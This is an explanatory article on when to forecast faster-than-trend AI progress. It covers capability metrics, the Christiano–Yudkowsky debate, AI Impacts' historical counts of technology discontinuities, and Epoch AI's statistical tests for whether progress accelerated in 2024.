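# Trend extrapolation and proposed breakthroughs: when to forecast faster-than-trend AI progress

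## What does it mean to say that progress will beat the trend?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by fitting a line or curve through repeated measurements and extending it beyond the last one. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters mostly measure what the best existing systems can do, so the fitted line is a capability trend. People often object that such a forecast is too slow because a specific change, or mechanism, is on the way, such as better training data or AI systems that do part of the work of AI research. Judging this objection requires knowing what produced the trend and which of three different forecasts the person means by "faster than the trend".

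### How a capability trend is made

A forecaster needs a score that can compare models released years apart. Two such scores come up constantly.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by their time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, runs models on the same tasks, and works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. So a model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

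The other score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). Epoch gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results at once. This puts even two models with no test in common on the same scale. Because the points have no natural unit, Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A gain of 15 points is therefore three quarters of the distance between those two models, and it makes no sense to call a model with twice the points "twice as capable".

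Next, the forecaster keeps only the models that set a new record, since the trend is in the best available capability. For example, Epoch's frontier line excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1 points in July 2026, because Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 a month before. The forecaster then chooses a baseline window, the span of past data that the line has to fit, before fitting the line. The slope depends on where this window starts. Epoch starts its current line in September 2024, with the first models trained to reason at length before they answer, and gets a slope of 14 points a year.

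Time horizons grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where one, two, four and eight hours are evenly spaced. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂H₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. A straight line on this scale therefore means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Forecasters plot the ECI on an ordinary linear axis, where a straight line means a gain of the same number of points every year.

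### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose the index has been gaining 15 points a year, and somebody predicts that it will rise faster. They might mean a level jump, which is a one-time gain that puts progress ahead of the trend before the old rate resumes. They might mean a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate. Or they might mean that the trend was always curved, and that whoever extrapolated it mistook a short stretch of the curve for a straight line. The last row below shows this third case, in which the index gained 10 points the year before last and 15 last year, and the annual gain keeps growing by 5 points each year.

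| Case | What happens | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Lead over the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 15 points every year | 15 | 45 | none |
| Level jump | 15 extra points at once, then 15 a year | 30 | 60 | 1 year, and it stays 1 year |
| Slope change | 30 points every year | 30 | 90 | 1 year, then 3 years |
| Never straight | 20 points, then 25, then 30 | 20 | 75 | 4 months, then 2 years |

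After one year, the level jump and the slope change produce the same total, so measuring the total at that date cannot distinguish them, even though they imply results 30 points apart two years later. The bend is even harder to detect after one year because it is only 5 points above the trend line, while Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than 6 points wide. By the third year, the bend is higher than the level jump.

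A one-time gain can look like acceleration when an exponential trend is plotted on an ordinary axis. For example, a time horizon of one hour that doubles every six months reaches 4 hours after one year and 64 after three. A one-time doubling at the start raises those figures to 8 and 128. The gap between the two forecasts grows from 4 hours to 64, but on a logarithmic axis it is constant, because progress is six months ahead at both dates and the doubling time hasn't changed.

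The last column measures a lead in years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also measures the size of a discontinuity, an abrupt jump in level, by the number of years of past progress needed for the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) The definition leaves how to extrapolate past progress to judgement, which can greatly affect the result.

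The board game Go shows how hard it can be to measure how far progress beat the trend, even in hindsight. In September 2021, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued about the pace of AI for years, discussed how far ahead of schedule DeepMind's Go programs had been. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating computed from game results), and that AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the 2012 system. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years early. He lowered this to about 10 to account for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings. Earlier the same day, using a rougher unit, he had said 5 or 6, so his estimate nearly doubled within a day. Yudkowsky distrusted the unit and suspected that somebody had picked it in hindsight to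 make the jump look smaller. Christiano answered that his graph of the old rate dated from 2014, before the jump.

The world economy is the standard example of a curve that was never straight. *Hyperbolic growth* gives the successive doubling times of world output since the year 0, from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. A forecaster who fitted a constant doubling time to the growth up to 1765 would have greatly underestimated growth over the next century, even though the pattern of shrinking doubling times continued. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that such a curve can be called continuous, because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. It calls the curve "continuous, but fast". Extrapolating the acceleration would have failed too, because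 the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975 was followed by one of 20 years and then one of more than 20.

### The case for the line and the case for the mechanism

A capability trend reflects more causes than anyone can list. They include bigger budgets, faster chips, better data and hundreds of small improvements in method, as well as delays and failed ideas, all in the proportions in which they occurred. A forecaster who reasons from mechanisms tends to remember the good ideas and forget the delays. Christiano thinks that extrapolation works "extraordinarily well" compared with other ways of forecasting, and that forecasters should first ask whether a prediction extends a trend, and how far.

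His explanation is a kind of law of large numbers. One clever idea can move the record a long way when few people work on a problem, but when thousands do, each idea is small relative to the total and overall progress becomes predictable. Christiano calls this the difference between innovation and industry, and he thinks that deep learning, the method behind current AI, was turning into an industry. Go was not yet an industry when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took it up, because the record had belonged to individual programmers. He expects perhaps one innovation worth as much as a tenfold larger model for any given important task, but he thinks such ideas account for a minority of the progress.

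However, a line fitted to past data won't reflect a change in the trend's causes until new measurements come in. Yudkowsky regards graphs as "surface phenomena", less stable than the processes underneath. His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* extended the growth of computing power into the next century. Yudkowsky says Moravec got the computing power right but nearly everything he derived from it wrong, because he left out a second curve, progress in algorithms.

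Christiano did not accept this history. Moravec had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach human-scale computing power before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano treated the later date as the forecast and thought it rather good for 1988, while Yudkowsky treated the earlier date as the forecast and judged it a failure. Both were using the same trend line, but they disagreed about which point on it mattered. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns this into a general objection. It grants that a line that has been steady for many years will often continue for another year or two, but argues that people can't learn from the line what they want to know, which is the height at which something important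 happens in the world.

### What each side thinks the other overlooks

Christiano expects economic growth to accelerate far beyond its current trend. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) predicted that world output would double within some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. World output now takes 20 years or more to double, so even the four-year doubling would be a large acceleration. Christiano argues that people will be able to see the acceleration coming, because before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it and measure it.

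Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through this argument step by step. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a cause can produce a large change in its effect. In a nuclear pile, each atom that splits causes, on average, some number of others to split. If that number is 0.999, a reaction that starts with one splitting has practically died out after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, only about 0.2% higher, the reaction has grown about 22,000-fold. He made a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, which in his view added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

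Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano overestimates how efficient the world is. Christiano expects so much money to go into every promising path that nobody can get far ahead on any of them. Yudkowsky answers that the decisive prototype is often a marginal project in a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was compared with everything people were then spending on transport. He also distrusts the record of smooth trends. He says "trend lines permit anything", because somebody can always find a curve that fits afterwards.

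Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overlooks what happens between a prototype and its consequences. The Wright brothers' machine had to become much better before it mattered, and while it became better it turned into an industry, with an industry's steady progress. His other complaint is about keeping score. Yudkowsky kept saying that developments such as AlphaGo had caught people like Christiano off guard, yet he would not say in advance which trend would break next. Christiano offered to bet on practically any quantity. Yudkowsky answered that in 2015 he could not have named Go, and that he would have to bet on a whole portfolio of trends, at which point Cotra remarked that the disagreement must then be about how many trends in a basket break upwards. (The two men did later find a bet, on competition mathematics.)

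Cotra's version seems the most useful part of the exchange, because it makes the disagreement partly a matter of counting. Yudkowsky's examples show that a sudden change can follow a smooth record, but not how often this happens, which a forecaster needs to know. Christiano's argument depends on many well-funded people already working on the thing in question, and a forecaster can check whether they are. Over short periods, the two men's views are closer than they sound, since Yudkowsky said that with two years of trend on a dataset he would not necessarily predict a break.

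### Four questions for a proposed mechanism

One can judge a particular mechanism without settling any of this. Whoever proposes it should be able to answer the following.

1. Is it new to the data? AI developers were improving their methods throughout the period that the line covers, so the slope already includes improvements of the usual kind. Some of them, as Christiano remarked about changes in model design, only keep progress on the old line. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil whether machine superintelligence might shift his graph of computing power, and Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was precisely how the graph would stay on trend.

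2. How large is it? The natural unit is time on the old trend. On a line of 15 points a year, a method worth 5 points buys four months. The answer also has to include whether the gain comes once or every year.

3. Will it arrive in time? A method worth 15 points that takes two years to reach finished models adds nothing to a forecast for next year. First versions also tend to work badly, so the date of the idea is a poor guide to the date of the effect.

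4. What else would have happened without it? The right comparison is with the progress that other work would have brought. The researchers and chips that go into a new method come from somewhere, and older sources of progress may be running dry. Suppose a new method really does add 10 points a year, while everything else slows from 15 points to 5. The mechanism is then new, large and on time, and the index still gains 15 points a year.

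## How often have technology trends jumped or sped up?

The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky may be partly about how many trends break. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, counted breaks in other technologies' trends to find a base rate, meaning how often abrupt changes had happened in comparable past cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the strength of chess programs.

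### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technical changes that might have been abrupt. The researchers gathered these by asking questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each case they investigated, they chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and pieced together a history of the records.

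AI Impacts then gave each new record a size, the number of years it came ahead of the earlier trend. They divided the gain over the previous record by the average rate of progress up to that record, then subtracted the years between the two records. In their example, a trend has been gaining two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the development came 95 years early. If the record rises from m₀ in year t₀ to m₁ in year t₁, and the old rate is r, the size is (m₁ − m₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀). For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

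AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is worth at least ten years of progress and "large" if it is worth at least a hundred, so the 95-year example falls just short of "large". Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stands still for a century and then catches up in one step shows no jump. The group also left out first appearances, since any measure that starts at zero would show infinitely many years of progress on its first day.

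Poor data can also inflate the number of years in a jump. If a trend has only four points spread over six centuries, the fifth will probably miss any line through them. A researcher therefore called a jump "robust" only if they judged it to be clearly outside every plausible continuation of the old trend. The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which exceeded a century, but only 14 of the 39 were robust. Neither the printing press nor Eli Whitney's cotton gin was judged robust.

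### What the count shows

Those 14 jumps came from ten events, some of which caused jumps in more than one trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
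| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
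| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

These are not the ten most important inventions in history. The first Atlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship could have delivered a long enough message sooner. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no jump in any of the syphilis figures the group checked. The drug it replaced seems to have worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it.

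Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump during the period studied. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, and they accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend. Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought.

The four figures are compatible and differ only because they have different denominators. For example, suppose a trend has 70 records in 1,000 years, and one of them is a jump about eleven times as large as an ordinary step. The chance of a jump is then 0.1% per year and 1.4% per record, and the jump accounts for 14% of the total progress.

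A forecaster's prior for AI depends heavily on which of these figures they use. Over the next three years, 0.1% a year gives a 0.3% chance of a jump. If the field sets ten new records in that time, 1.4% per record gives 13%. A forecaster asking whether AI will cross a particular distant level by a jump, whatever the date, might start from 14%. The annual figure makes sense if jumps depend on elapsed time, and the per-record figure if they depend on work. AI developers set several records a year, whereas builders took seven thousand years to raise the tallest structure from five metres to thirteen, so the annual figure seems the worse guide for AI. But records set within weeks of each other tend to be small steps, and 1.4% is probably too high for those.

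The annual figure depends on the averaging method. The 0.1% is the mean of the trends' individual rates. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, it got about 0.02% a year, mainly because a few trends go back thousands of years with hardly any data.

### What people could have known beforehand

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had roughly 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or over 3,000 with a straight-line fit or with gunpowder left out. The jump is far off the earlier trend whichever curve is fitted, because all the earlier explosives released chemical energy, and a nucleus holds vastly more energy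 than a chemical bond.

A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, which may be why no series of weaker nuclear weapons came first. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile is about this threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the pile's sudden change from inert to reactive is distinct from the jump in the power of weapons. AI Impacts attributes the size of that jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

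AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* recounts that from about 1939, physicists mostly came to believe nuclear weapons were possible, and the United States built one within a few years at a cost of about $23 billion in 2018 money. AI Impacts suggests that the government may have spent so much because scientists could foresee the jump, which would explain why the spending came so soon after the physics. If so, a physicist in 1940 who reasoned from the mechanism had a far better forecast than anyone who extrapolated the trend, though a forecaster in 1935 had no mechanism to reason from.

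The jump was in explosive power per weight, though. The early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development costs included, while TNT cost around $10,500 per ton. The estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people have already looked hard for every small improvement on them.

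Intercontinental missiles were more predictable. Before 1957, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane, at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 missile then raised the speed to about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the previous trend. But a ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its path, so its range depends on its speed when the engines shut off. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so any ballistic missile that could make it had to be far faster than an aeroplane.

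Rockets had been slower than planes, but their speed had been rising faster. Grace thinks that someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump. The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, followed a similar pattern. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend in ocean liner speeds if it could have crossed. By the time planes had the range, they were four times as fast as the ships. In both cases, a technology that could not yet compete was improving faster than the record-holders, but the trend in records didn't show it. Forecasters can look for such technologies.

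The third case, superconductors, had both a level jump and a slope change. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance below some temperature. From 1911 onwards, physicists raised the highest such temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year. The accepted theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, the first of the cuprates, reached roughly that limit. This surprised theorists but was too close to the earlier records to count as a robust jump. A second cuprate passed 90 K the following year, 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and others reached about 125 K by 1988. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old one.

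### When a jump brings a faster rate

Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. When the Fairey Delta 2 took the airspeed record in 1956, 19 years ahead of trend, the record's growth rate rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. Grace inferred that further fast progress is much more likely just after a jump, though she called this a quick observation that somebody should check.

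The 14 out of 15 figure is the share of slope changes that came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the share of jumps that came with a slope change. Of the 20 trends with a jump of ten years or more, six had no sharp change of rate. A change of rate may also be temporary. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Part of the link between jumps and slope changes may also come from how jumps are measured. When progress suddenly becomes steeper and records are sparse, the first point on the new line already lies far above the old one and counts as a jump, as seems to have happened with Djoser's pyramid.

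### The ship that was 400, 41 or 11 years early

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the Great Eastern, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships overall, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. If warship size grew exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

However, the warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve with ever shorter doubling times like the one world output followed for centuries. On a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early by capacity and 13 by weight, and the eleven jumps in capacity in the navy's own record disappear.

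Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, got a third answer. The forecaster looked at length, and at how long the rest of the world took to catch up. Nobody launched a longer ship until 1899, which makes the Great Eastern 41 years early. He had the same trouble with the record for travelling around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if one counts the hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if one counts halvings of the time. (The first of these trends would soon have predicted journeys of negative length.)

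The ship may still have been a jump, even though a hyperbola fits it. That hyperbola rises to infinity in the late 1860s, but after the ship, nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Anyone who extrapolated the curve in 1858 would have made a terrible forecast. Choosing a curve afterwards because it removes the surprise does not show that the curve could have predicted anything.

### How far the sample can be trusted

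AI Impacts found many jumps because it searched for them, and it warns that its 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. The trends also overlap, since four of the ten big events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Other errors lower the count, because the group studied some trends only for short periods and the robustness test excluded jumps that were probably real.

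How often a trend jumped depended heavily on what it measured. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends tracked something close to a product's main purpose, and they had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Scores such as the ECI are closer to this last group, since developers are trying to raise capability. Neither of AI Impacts' two AI trends had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs were at most about four years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

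In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to get around the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read up on each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

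For the technologies with a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. From this, Sempere estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that has such a jump at all, and so about 0.1% a year for one picked at random. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the match is weaker support than it appears because it depends on the guess of a third. For AI, he raised the numbers intuitively to a 30% chance that it is the kind of technology that jumps and a 2% chance a year if it is. That comes to just under 2% over three years.

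One reader replied that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was close to useless for thinking about AI. The reader argued that people with enough hindsight and enough archives can make anything look continuous, even a pandemic, and that it is better to ask whether the effects were sudden for those who had to react. As an example, the reader asked whether large ships were a continuous development from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan. Sempere answered that he had not made sudden changes look gradual, and that if he had, his 24% would be too low.

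Another reader, who had worked on the AI Impacts data, compared the two lists. AI Impacts had already applied its procedure to eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight. So his guess of a third was reasonable, perhaps a little low. But some of his entries were as broad as "robotics", and a broad field contains many technologies, any of which may jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of his broad entries and 24% of his narrow ones, though 50 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

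### Money and ideas

Sempere called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "maybe" a discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the previous largest language model, which Microsoft had introduced only months earlier. A reader objected that OpenAI had just spent more to move further along a known relation between size and performance. On that view, any jump was in spending, which forecasters can consider separately by asking who has the money and whether anyone shows signs of committing it.

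Several of the jumps in AI Impacts' cases seem to have depended on demand. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, roughly two and a half times the previous record, apparently because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. Jumps like this may be a poor guide to how often new ideas break trends.

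The same reader estimated how far ahead of trend a secret Manhattan Project for AI would have put the field. He assumed the project would cost about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending ten thousand times as much would have put AI slightly less than four years ahead, because developers were already increasing their computing power so quickly. This is below AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years.

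This makes the dataset hard to apply to AI, because a year of progress is a much bigger change in a fast-moving field than in bridge-building. If a time horizon doubles every six months, a ten-year jump is 20 doublings, which would turn a one-hour horizon into about 120 years of continuous work. A hundred-year jump is hardly imaginable. Yet a jump of only two years would make most forecasts for next year badly wrong, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it.

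### One break in ten years

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks AI has had perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that massively broke the trend. One was deep learning at a substantial scale, starting with AlexNet. The other, which he marks with a question mark, was training ever larger models on general text, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1. He leaves out the reasoning models of 2025, which he thinks probably caused progress only somewhat above trend. This suggests about one massive break every ten years, though he is not confident and would also accept one every 20 years or one every seven.

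If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate of one every ten years, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−3/10), or 26%. Greenblatt's alternative rates give 14% and 35%. AI Impacts' estimate of 0.1% a year gives 0.3%, nearly ninety times lower than 26%.

Much of this gap comes from the definition of a break. AlexNet is first on Greenblatt's list, but AI Impacts checked it and found no jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' own data contain 14 jumps if only clear jumps of a hundred years or more count, and 88 if any jump of ten years or more counts. If the annual rate rose in proportion, it would go from 0.3% to about 2%. The pace of the work explains another part of the difference, since the historical trends include long stretches when few people were trying and records were rare. Greenblatt also looks at AI as a whole, so he can notice a break in any important ability,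 whereas AI Impacts tracked one fixed measure at a time. Finally, he chose his two cases by memory and judgement, without a formula or a list of the candidates that failed to qualify.

For a forecast of the next few years, his figure seems the better place to start, because it concerns the right field and the right size of event. But it is very uncertain, because it rests on only two events in 20 years. A standard 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one break in 56 years to one in three, which implies a 5% to 61% chance of at least one break over three years. That range doesn't account for doubt about whether GPT-1 belongs on the list.

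The 26% also covers massive breakthroughs from any source, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a single named mechanism accounts for only part of it. Greenblatt, for example, gives the rate in a footnote to his essay, but in the main text he argues that one popular candidate, better RL environments (automatically scored tasks on which developers train models by trial and reward), will probably not push progress above the trend.

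## How can a forecaster tell whether AI progress has already sped up?

Whether a proposed breakthrough would beat the trend depends on the baseline, and AI progress since 2024 gives a different baseline from the years before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, cites METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible change to about every four months in 2024. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 11, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64. Suppose somebody expects better training data to bring a 30-fold increase in that time. They are forecasting acceleration relative to the older trend but a slowdown relative to the newer one.

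Whatever caused a recent change of rate is also in the newer line already, so adding its effect again would be double counting.

### One line or two

The usual test is to fit one line and then two lines to the record scores, and check whether two fit so much better that the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Epoch AI ran this test on ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record.

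1. Fit one line to the records. The best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.
2. Fit two lines that meet at a break. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest sum, which was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast.
3. Penalise the extra parameters. Two lines can never fit worse than one, because nothing stops them from having the same slope. One line has two parameters, a height and a slope, and the broken line has two more, the second slope and the date.
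4. Compare the penalised scores. The lower one wins.

Two common criteria penalise extra parameters. Both start from n × ln(RSS/n), where n is the number of records and RSS is the sum of squared distances. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln n, which is 2.8 for 17 records. The broken line lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The n × ln(RSS/n) term fell by 9.2, which means the sum of squared distances shrank by about 42%, but the AIC's penalty for two extra parameters offset 4 of that. The resulting odds in favour of the broken line are 13.5 to 1 on the AIC and 5.7 to 1 on the BIC.

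These odds are probably too generous. Trying 5,000 dates and keeping the best gives the broken line more chances to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would. Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 records, allowing repeats, and the broken line scored better on the AIC in 90% of them and on the BIC in about 80%. Epoch's 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. So the evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

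### The acceleration of 2024

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but apparently by less. With the same test, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October of that year. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, which multiplies the horizon by 28 over two years, well short of 64. The two results are also not independent, because both series include many of the same models.

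Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but its 90% range for the date of the break in the ECI ends before any had been released. The range runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024.

The method may have caused this, because it forces the two lines to meet. If a level jump and a slope change happen together, joined lines can reach the higher level only by bending too early. The current line of 14 points a year comes from a newer analysis, in which Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models and let them have different heights. The non-reasoning line rises by only 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross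 in February 2024, seven months before those models came out. So there seems to have been both a level jump and a slope change in 2024.

Misdating a model can also move a break in the trend. The first analysis counted Gemini 1.5 Pro as a record of 132.3 points in May 2024. Epoch's newer table has two versions of that model, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. Placing the higher score in May makes progress before the reasoning models look faster.

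Reasoning may not account for all of the acceleration. In Epoch's newer table, the best non-reasoning score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. The average of 6 points a year combines these two periods, and progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up in 2024 too. This is weak evidence, because the 90% interval for GPT-4, the first point on that line, is more than 9 points wide.

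### Eight curves through the same points

A break test can only choose among the shapes it is given. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight. Three use straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with at most one break. The other five bend upwards, ranging from a curve whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

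Epoch compared the shapes by their predictions instead of using penalties. It fitted each shape to the early records only, measured the error in predicting later ones, then added one more record and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. This test mimics forecasting and gives a curve no credit for fitting past noise.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three measures best overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact shape of the trend.

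The shape that won the test on the ECI benefited partly from hindsight. In June 2024, when the test begins, nobody could have known that a second line was about to start or which models would belong on it. The label for those models is also imprecise, as Epoch AI points out, because it covers several changes that developers made within a few months. They started using more computation to produce each answer, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning.

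The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. But the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

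Epoch's newer data show no clear sign that the acceleration has continued. The best ECI score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9 points a year.

### How soon a break becomes visible

The 2024 break is easier to see now than it was at the time. To find out how long detection takes, Ho and colleagues simulated data with a known acceleration. In their simulation, AI capability improves linearly until 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these capabilities and difficulties, then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. They fitted a broken line to the best models' estimated capabilities and flagged an acceleration if the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first.

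The method detected the acceleration about three months after it began. Noise in the scores affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method detected an eightfold speed-up hardly any sooner than a doubling.

Three months seems optimistic for real data. On Epoch AI's current trend, a new record has come roughly every 53 days, so three months would add one or two data points. In the simulation, progress also changes speed abruptly and then follows a new trend line, whereas real progress can include one-time jumps and models that turn out unusually well or badly.

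The method also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method detected one anyway 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate doubled in the past year, and the method would certainly detect a doubling. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

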